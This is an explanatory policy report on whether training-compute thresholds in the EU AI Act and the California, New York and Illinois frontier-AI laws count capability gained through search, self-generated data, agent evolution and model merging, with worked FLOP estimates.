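# Whether training-compute thresholds can govern AI capabilities gained through open-ended search

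## Training compute, inference compute and three kinds of search

A training-compute threshold is a legal line on the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Developers whose models cross it take on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers), and California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?* Compute here means the total number of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares to the distance a car has covered as opposed to its speed.

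A training-compute threshold makes sense if a model's abilities come from training. Models can also gain ability from open-ended search, which means generating many candidate answers, programs or models, testing them, and building on the best with no fixed stopping point. Some of this search happens after training, and some happens during training but adds little to the total training compute. Whether a threshold still identifies the models that matter depends on how much ability comes from search, and on who uses the compute and when.

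### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the training program runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring program or another judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, without changing its weights.

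The usual cost estimates go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass (the calculation that turns input into a prediction) takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training needs a backward pass as well, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and that takes about 4 more. Hence two rules of thumb:

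- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

Reinforcement learning uses both inference compute and training compute. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and if the developer then trains on that token, it takes a further 6.

A hypothetical model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens (15 trillion) would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 10% below the EU's threshold. That amount of data is realistic, since Meta trained its small Llama 3 8B model on 15 trillion tokens, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

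The example model has 150 training tokens per parameter, well above the textbook rule of thumb that about 20 gives the best predictions for a fixed amount of training compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, 9 × 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 2.7 × 10^11 parameters. Developers often exceed this ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run for years afterwards. So a developer who expects heavy use is already using extra training compute to save inference compute, even without search.

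Generating a token with the example model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth of the model's training compute. A search that generates a billion tokens on a single problem uses 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/45,000 of the training compute. To match its training compute, the model would have to generate 4.5 × 10^13 tokens, three times as many as it trained on. This factor of three holds for any model to which the two formulas apply. No ordinary user generates close to that many tokens, but a popular service can, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the cumulative inference compute of widely used systems at up to several orders of magnitude above their training compute.

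These formulas are approximations with known errors. Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used to compare each token with the earlier tokens in its context. That compute is small while the context is short relative to the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network), but by their fuller formula it equals the main term once the context reaches twelve times the width. If the example model had 80 layers, its width would be about 10,000, and the compute per token would double by a context of roughly 120,000 tokens, which long searches can reach.

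The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act offer the 6 × formula for "some dense large" language models. A footnote defines "large" by comparing the model's number of parameters with a twelfth of the context length, whereas the original condition used the model's width instead of its number of parameters. Practically every language model meets the Commission's version, so the footnote does little to help readers identify when the formula fails.

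The word "dense" is a more important qualification, because many recent models are sparse. In a sparse model, a small routing network sends each token to a few sub-networks, called experts, and only those experts process it. For such a model, the parameter count in both formulas should include only the active parameters. A sparse model with 10^12 parameters, a tenth of them active for any one token, uses about as much compute per token as the example model, although it stores ten times as many weights.

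Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. As Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Even at that speed, the example model would need about 47,000 chip-weeks. The European Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the 10^25 threshold.

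### Why regulators chose training compute

The case for compute thresholds rested on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that prediction error (the "loss") fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. On their fit, ten times the compute, used efficiently, cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, though with jumps and exceptions. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute correlates only imperfectly with loss, as does loss with capability and capability with risk. Compute was still attractive as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, by multiplying planned parameters by planned tokens. Large amounts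 of compute are also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. And in 2024 the training done after pretraining looked negligible. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1 per cent of pretraining compute and recommended leaving it out of the count.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper published in July 2023, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a training-compute threshold. It argued that a threshold of this type is "very simple, objective" and knowable in advance, and it estimated that the compute alone for a model of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more. Three months later, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on the training, security and safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models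 trained mainly on biological sequence data, and both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called the 10^26 figure arbitrary and argued that smaller models trained on less data can also set a capability frontier.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By then the EU had adopted its own threshold, and the two state laws later reused the order's 10^26 threshold.

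### Three routes from search to capability

The simplest kind of search is long inference on one task. A trained model gets more compute for a single problem and uses it to reason at greater length, or to make many separate attempts from which a verifier (a test, proof checker or scoring program) picks the best. The model may also work inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and a search procedure, and repeat that procedure for days. The weights don't change, and all of this compute is used after training. Whoever runs the model pays for it, and that may be a customer the developer has never met. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes the field as midway through a shift from scaling training to scaling inference. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, says some of these methods use about as much compute as a small training run.

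Training on self-generated data works differently, because the gain ends up in the weights. A model writes solutions, a verifier or another model filters them, and the developer uses those that pass to train either the same model or a different one. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a recent version of this process. It starts by labelling every problem unsolvable, collects more worked solutions for the ones the model still fails, and fine-tunes on them. Once the model can solve a problem often enough, the problem moves into RL, with more attempts per problem until the model has mastered it. Finally, the researchers retrain from the initial model to avoid the forgetting that repeated rounds of training can cause. This approach uses compute for both generation and training, nearly all of it before the improved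 model reaches users. The effect on small models can be large. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a Microsoft model of 1.3 billion parameters that beat models ten times its size after training on clean, synthetic text of textbook quality.

In population-based search, a program keeps many candidates, varies them, scores the results and uses the better ones to produce the next generation. The candidates can be computer programs that a language model rewrites, or agents, meaning scaffolds with their prompts and tools. In both cases the underlying model stays fixed and the improvement is stored outside it, in a file that anyone can copy. If the candidates are themselves models, the survivors' weights differ from those of their ancestors. The search can take place before or after release. If the example model writes a million candidate programs of 5,000 tokens each, it uses about 10^21 FLOP, roughly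 1/9,000 of its training compute. Running the candidates to score them takes additional compute, which neither formula includes.

| Route | Do the weights change? | When the spending happens | Where the gain ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long inference on one task | No | After training, on every task | In that one result |
| Self-generated data | Yes | Mostly before the improved model's release | In the new weights |
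| Population of programs or agents | No | Before or after release | In code outside the model |
| Population of models | Yes | Usually before release | In the surviving models' weights |

More efficient training, which is easy to mistake for search, also lets a model below the threshold do what once required a model above it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match the example model nine months later with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP and no search. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggested in 2023 that the threshold could fall by formula as algorithms improve, but this would not address search that a customer starts after release.

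### Three ways for a threshold to miss a capability

A training-compute threshold can miss a capability gained through search because the search compute is not counted, because it is counted but is too small to matter, or because someone uses it after the legal test has been applied. Each case needs a different fix, so the examples below work through them separately, with numbers.

Which compute goes uncounted depends on how regulators define training compute. Suppose a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, which may have taken 10^26 FLOP to train. The small model owes much of its ability to the stronger model's training, but the European Commission's guidelines allow the developer to leave that compute out of the small model's total. Regulators could close this kind of gap by rewriting the definition, if they could also find a way to measure the additional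 compute it covered.

A better definition of training compute does not help when the search adds little to the total. Suppose the example model writes 10^12 tokens of attempted solutions, and its developer trains it on the tenth that pass a verifier. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on the survivors takes 6 × 10^22. Even with the discarded attempts counted, the total rises only from 9 × 10^24 to 9.26 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under the threshold. If this round of training made the model far better at finding software flaws, for example, its measured compute would still have risen by only 3 per cent. To catch the change, a regulator would need either a lower threshold, which would also cover many harmless models, or a measure other than compute.

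Even a well-placed threshold based on a complete count of training compute misses compute used after training. The EU, US and UK regimes that Ansari tabulates attach no obligation to inference. If a company ran the example model until it had generated 5 × 10^13 tokens, it would use 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's threshold, but the model's training compute would still be 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Searches that produce something dangerous might need only a tiny fraction of that inference compute. To cover them, a law would have to require reassessment after release or attach its duties to something other than the finished model.

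A single project can avoid a threshold in more than one of these ways. Before release, a developer might use 10^21 FLOP to evolve a scaffold for the example model without changing its weights. Whether that counts as training compute is open to dispute, but the model would fall on the same side of the threshold either way. Customers could then continue the same search themselves.

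## What current laws count as training compute

The EU defines training compute in one sentence of the AI Act and an annex of guidelines that addresses particular kinds of compute. California and New York each address it in one sentence, leaving much for regulators and courts to work out.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The legal test is therefore capability, and crossing the compute threshold shifts the burden of proof to the company. Companies that provide models in this class must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the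 models secure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a company can rebut the presumption. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can attach evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures don't support a rebuttal, because the Commission regards them as managing a systemic risk that still exists. The company's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the model is no longer classified as having systemic risk, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

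The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the types of input and output among the criteria. A company whose model is designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. This power matters for search because the Commission could use it on a small model that had become unusually capable through self-generated data, whatever its compute total.

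Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could require an amendment. Search isn't among the examples, but the list isn't exhaustive.

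The threshold has not changed so far. In 2025 the news service MLex reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local firms, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), while work on the criteria for systemic risk had become a lower priority. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

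The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This postponed many rules for high-risk systems, but the National Law Review notes that the provisions on general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which incorporates the Omnibus, still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026. The threshold had also become easier to enforce on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

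### What the EU guidelines include

Article 51 refers to compute "used for its training" without listing what that covers. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends it to activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The guidelines give more detail. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

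The guidelines use training compute for two purposes and count it differently for each. The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission chose that figure because it is typical for models with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data; its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A model above the threshold must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an exceptionally versatile model below the threshold can qualify.

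For the 10^23 threshold, companies count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. For the 10^25 threshold, they generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This is broader than the starting point outside experts suggested to the Commission. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to weight updates, then allowing specific exclusions. It also warned that long inference, synthetic data and self-play were weakening the link between pretraining compute and capability.

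The rules are most explicit about synthetic data. A developer that trains on generated data that isn't public must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. The compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count, because nobody may be able to tell that data apart from other public data. The exemption doesn't distinguish between data that a developer found and data that it generated and published itself. Read literally, it would let a developer exclude the generation compute by publishing the data first, although the Commission might well object.

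The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the stronger "parent" model in distillation, but the compute the parent uses to generate unpublished training examples seems to count, since those examples are synthetic data. If a parent with 10^12 active parameters generates 10^12 tokens for the example model from the previous section, that adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP and raises the smaller model's total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, over the threshold.

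The annex on training compute does not use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL). Compute used to update the weights during RL certainly counts. Compute used to generate the model's attempts almost certainly counts too, because the attempts contribute to the model's capabilities and are usually private. The exclusions cover compute used to train auxiliary models, including reward models, which score attempts during RL. No specific rule covers the compute used to run a reward model, but it probably counts under the general rule.

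When a developer combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, the guidelines require adding together the compute used to train each model. Two independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each are below the threshold, but a model made by merging them counts as 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds it, even though the merge itself takes hardly any compute.

Failed experiments don't count if their only contribution was what the staff learned from them. This exclusion covers exploratory research that leads to better training techniques, and attempts at synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards. It is hard to reconcile with the rule that rejected samples count. If a developer rejects 90 of 100 samples and uses the rest, all 100 count, but if it discards the whole batch, none do. When a pretraining run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the compute used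 before that copy was saved presumably counts, while the compute used between the save and the failure doesn't, because it didn't contribute to the final weights.

Companies can also leave out model evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and calculations repeated only to save memory. They count every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Many of the remaining ambiguities are smaller than the 30 per cent error the Commission allows in an estimate, so they will rarely affect whether a model crosses the threshold unless it is already close or the search is very large.

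The rules also leave unclear when the counting stops. The guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run and continuing through release and use, and anything the provider does to develop it further during that time belongs to the same model. A company whose first estimate is below 10^25 must therefore keep tracking its total and notify the Commission if later training takes it over. But Recital 111 refers only to activities "prior to deployment". A provider that added a large round of RL a year after release could cite the recital to argue that the new compute didn't count, and the Commission could cite its guidelines in reply.

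The 10^23 threshold also seems unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed it as current at the end of July 2026. The firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but both the European Commission's page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and the document itself give the date as 18 July 2025.

### When another company modifies the model

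A company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission's indicative cutoff for a significant change is additional training compute equal to a third of the original model's. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

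The threshold for modifications is relative because a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. Most modifiers who reach the threshold take on duties, such as documenting the new training data, that cover only the modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is presumed to be too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes companies that become providers this way as exceptional, and the guidelines say that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

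Under the one-third rule, a modified model can pass the 10^25 threshold without any company having to notify the Commission. If a company downloads the example model, with its 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and trains it for a further 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On these figures, the original developer doesn't have to notify because it never crossed 10^25, and the second company doesn't have to because its modification used only 22 per cent of the original compute. The Commission could still decide that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative, but it would first have to find out about the model.

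The rule also assumes that the size of a capability change roughly follows the compute used to make it. That assumption is much less safe when a verifier selects the training data, and a modifier could change what the model can do while staying far below the one-third threshold.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to foundation models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Unlike the Commission, the Legislature named reinforcement learning explicitly.

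A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and must report critical safety incidents. If the company and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarize for the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Revenue affects only how much a frontier developer has to do, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no duties as a frontier developer.

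SB 53 has no counterpart to the EU's presumption, so a developer above 10^26 can't argue that its model is too weak to matter, and no agency can designate a dangerous model below that figure. The Legislature partly anticipated this problem, stating in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes an annual review of the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

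The definition doesn't mention generating data. It also doesn't address rejected samples, distillation, merging or failed runs, all of which the EU guidelines address. Because the definition lists what the total "shall include", a regulator could argue that other compute also counts, but a developer could reply that generating a data set is not training.

Whether a law counts the compute used to generate training data can determine whether it covers a model. Training a model with 10^12 active parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model then generates 10^13 tokens of attempted solutions, that takes another 2 × 10^25, and fine-tuning it on the tenth that pass a verifier takes 6 × 10^24. Counting the generation raises the total from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.16 × 10^26 FLOP, which puts the model over SB 53's threshold of 10^26.

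If the developer organised the same work as reinforcement learning, the attempts would be harder to leave out of the total. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires attempts that can be scored. Two developers could run much the same search and reach different totals because one generated its data first and trained afterwards. The EU's 10^23 threshold has a similar weakness, because it counts only compute that directly updates the weights. Under the same procedure, a model with 10^9 parameters would total 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP on that narrow count, which is below the threshold, and 1.16 × 10^23 on a broad one, which is above it.

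According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. Unlike California's law, it also covered any model distilled from such a model. The 2026 amendment removed the cost test and the distillation clause. The distillation clause was the only provision in these state laws that would have covered a small model that got its capabilities from a large one.

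The remaining definition is almost the same as California's. The text published by the New York State Senate has the same 10^26 figure and the same list of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the two laws as identical apart from a few qualifiers. New York's text also has the same gap on generated data and the same $500 million revenue tier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, even if they reach those models through an API (a connection that lets outside software send requests to a model). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

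Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and uses the same 10^26 figure and revenue tier, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main new requirement is an annual independent audit for large frontier developers, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first in the United States. The engrossed bill on the Illinois General Assembly site uses California's three-part definition of a foundation model. Illinois modeled its act on California's law, so fine-tuning and RL probably count in the same way, and the same questions about generated data probably apply.

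A Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much training compute brings a model within it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A definition in a federal statute could change the state rules, because California's review has to align its recommendations with any such definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

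### Search under each law

The table applies these definitions to the three routes from search to capability, with agents and merged models on separate rows. The EU rows refer to the 10^25 threshold. The Illinois entries assume that the state's definition works like California's.

| Route | Law | Counted | Not counted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user runs a week-long search on a fixed model | EU | Nothing | The user's inference | The same inference, if the provider later trains on the output |
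| | California, New York, Illinois | Nothing | The user's inference | As in the EU |
| A developer trains on filtered self-generated data | EU | Training; generating private data, including rejects | Generating public data; training a reward model | Running a verifier or reward model |
| | California, New York, Illinois | Training | Nothing named | Generating the data, whether kept or rejected |
| A company evolves a population of agents | EU | Any training of the underlying model | Search by customers after release | Search by the model's own provider before release |
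| | California, New York, Illinois | Any training by the model's developer | Search by companies that only build on others' models | Whether a scaffold can be a "material modification" |
| A company evolves merged models | EU | Training of all the weights in the final model | Experiments that only taught the staff something | Rejected candidates; shared ancestors; merges by another company |
| | California, New York, Illinois | Fine-tuning and RL by the model's developer | Nothing named | Whether the parents' compute adds up; rejected candidates |

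The week-long search is the easiest case, because none of its compute counts towards the training total under any of these laws. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips running at full speed for a week perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 2 per cent of the example model's training compute. Even a user who ran a much larger search, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the example model took to train, wouldn't become a provider under the EU's one-third rule, because the rule covers training compute and the search doesn't change the model's weights.

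The laws still cover some risks from such a search. Once a model is in the EU's systemic-risk class, its provider must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which should include the risk that customers run long searches with it. California requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. These duties apply only to models that have already crossed a threshold, so a search using a model below it triggers none of them.

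The rules become uncertain when the provider trains on what its users generated. Suppose the example model used 10^25 FLOP to write 5 × 10^13 tokens for customers, and its provider then trained on a small selection of them. A literal reading of the EU's rule on private synthetic data would count all 10^25 FLOP, roughly doubling the model's total. The provider has a good argument against this, because Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities" of the model, and it ran the model to serve customers and would have used the same compute without any plan to train on the results. That argument would be much weaker if the provider offered free access mainly to collect training data.

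In the EU, it is unclear whether the compute used to check filtered data counts. If the verifier is a language model that reads every attempt, checking can take as much compute as writing the attempts. The guidelines require developers to count the forward passes that generate the data, and checking doesn't generate any. But filtering clearly contributes to what the model learns, so it falls under the general rule. If the verifier is an ordinary program, such as a set of software tests, much of its work is integer operations, which are not included in a count of floating-point operations. The American state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, but only if running the tests is part of training.

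Evolving a population of agents raises the question of what counts as the model. The AI Act distinguishes a model from the AI system built around it, and a scaffold appears to be part of the system. If so, a provider could use any amount of compute to improve a scaffold without adding to the model's total. The contrary argument is that the general rule covers all compute that contributes to capabilities, and that the Commission recognises tools as relevant to capabilities. It strongly advises providers who argue that their model is not among the most advanced to describe the tools they expect the model to use. The first reading has more support in the text, though the Commission has given no example that settles the question.

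Under SB 53 the case for leaving scaffolds out is stronger. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The Legislature listed modification and combination separately, which suggests that combining a model with software doesn't count as modifying it. A scaffold is software combined with a model, so it probably isn't a "material modification". The New York definition uses the same phrase, so the same argument is likely to come up there.

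Merged models create the largest uncertainties, because a population search produces many candidates that don't survive. Suppose a developer starts from the example model and runs 20 generations of 100 variants, training each variant with 10^21 FLOP. The search uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP in all, but if the final model descends from one variant per generation, only 2 × 10^22 of that went into training its lineage. Including the example model's own training, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if every candidate counts, which is over the EU threshold, and 9.02 × 10^24 if only the final model's lineage counts.

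Under the Commission's rules, rejected candidates resemble both rejected data samples, which count, and failed experiments, which don't. The Commission excludes experiments on the grounds that they help only through lessons learnt by humans. An automated search doesn't need anyone to learn from the losing candidates, because the program uses their scores to decide which candidates to keep. The comparison with rejected samples is therefore better, and a cautious developer would count the whole population. The result under the state laws is harder to predict, because a losing candidate's training is fine-tuning, but of a model that the developer never releases.

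The guidelines also don't address how to count compute when merged models share an ancestor. If a developer merges two descendants of the example model, adding their full totals would count the original 9 × 10^24 FLOP twice and put almost any merge over the threshold. Counting the ancestor once seems more sensible and is consistent with a rule about compute the developer actually used.

A merge by another company is even harder to classify. The one-third rule compares the compute used for a modification with that of "the original model", but a merge has at least two originals. If the modification is only the averaging, its compute is close to zero and the company doesn't become a provider. If it includes the second model's training, the company could easily pass one third without having trained anything itself. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends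 to use, the required computing power to train the model. A company that downloads two models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and merges them has used almost no computing power, so it could plausibly deny being a frontier developer even if the merged model counted as a frontier model.

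## The case for keeping training compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the definitions have gaps. They claim only that a threshold should pick out the few models that deserve a close look, and that tests should then determine how dangerous those models are. Some mistakes are acceptable in a filter used this way, as long as it works early, costs little and is hard to cheat.

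### A crude measure for cheap duties

Heim and Koessler argue that capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger than training compute, but these are expensive and, unlike compute, hard to estimate before a model exists. Because compute is a crude measure, they would use it to trigger duties that cost little, such as notifying a regulator and evaluating the model. Only a more accurate measure should decide whether the developer has to restrict the model. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them once evaluations show that they are unnecessary.

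Regulators in other fields already use simple thresholds as first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk closely only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. User numbers are easy to check, although a platform with 44 million users may well do more harm than one with 46 million. The assessments then examine in more detail the risks from platforms above the threshold.

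Outsiders can check compute too. A cloud company that rents chips to a developer can see how much compute the developer used without seeing the model's design or data, whereas anyone checking a capability test may need access to the model. Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. A developer might tune a model to score below a cutoff on one benchmark while losing little real ability, but training the same model with less compute makes it worse. Heim and Koessler limit this last claim to a fixed architecture and training algorithm. Search weakens the claim further, since a developer may be able to train with less compute and recover the lost ability afterwards.

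A high threshold also spares small organisations. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. But the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years, so a fixed threshold covers smaller companies over time. This is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and Heim and Koessler don't think the right direction is obvious.

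The Institute for Law and AI published a similar defence, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which treats compute as a trigger for further scrutiny and calls for a mechanism to update the threshold. It also argues that capabilities only the largest models have today will reach many smaller developers later, as algorithms improve. Examining the largest models first gives developers and regulators time to understand a danger and prepare defences before it spreads. On this argument, the threshold only has to catch the first model with a dangerous ability. Search undermines the argument only if somebody can use it to get a dangerous ability out of a small model before the large developers reach it.

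Abilities can also appear abruptly as models grow, which is another reason to watch the largest ones. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at arithmetic, and scores jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. It also suggests that courts could treat a large amount of training compute as evidence that a developer should have foreseen harm, even without a statutory threshold.

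American legislators have mostly imposed light duties on companies, as this defence recommends. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the modest bills, which mirror what companies already do, became law while the most demanding ones failed.

### How defenders answer the search objection

The philosopher Toby Ord and others object that the training-compute total doesn't reflect capability gained through search. Heim and Koessler acknowledge a version of this problem, citing estimates that improvements made after pretraining can match a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they would still count only pretraining. Because scaling laws relate performance to pretraining compute, Heim and Koessler see no evidence for a threshold based on a wider total. The largest language-model case they knew of used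 about 14 per cent of pretraining compute for fine-tuning, too little to change most totals. Many companies also fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring again after each round would burden all of them.

A defender can add that search amplifies a model's existing ability, so it needs a capable model to start from. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, and a verifier can recognise a correct answer. A hundred independent attempts then produce at least one success 63 per cent of the time. If a weaker model succeeds once in a million attempts, a hundred attempts produce a success only 0.01 per cent of the time. On this argument, a threshold that covers the strong models would also cover most of the models that are useful for search.

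However, a million attempts are affordable. If the example model from the first section, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts take 2 × 10^21 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price for training compute, that costs about $1,400. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, but a small group could afford even ten times as much. So the amplification argument holds where the weaker model has practically no chance of success, or where the searcher has no affordable way to tell which of the million answers is right. It is much less reassuring for tasks such as finding software flaws, where a program can often check the result.

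Defenders of compute thresholds have a better answer for models above the threshold, because evaluators can use search too. Heim and Koessler want evaluations to include fine-tuning and other enhancements, to draw out as much of the model's ability as possible. They would have the tests repeated periodically and whenever enhancements amount to a new family of models, but not for every minor variant.

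The EU has adopted much the same approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The Code's examples include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its inference compute, scaffolds and tools. At a minimum, the elicitation must match what the relevant malicious users could do and how people are likely to use the model.

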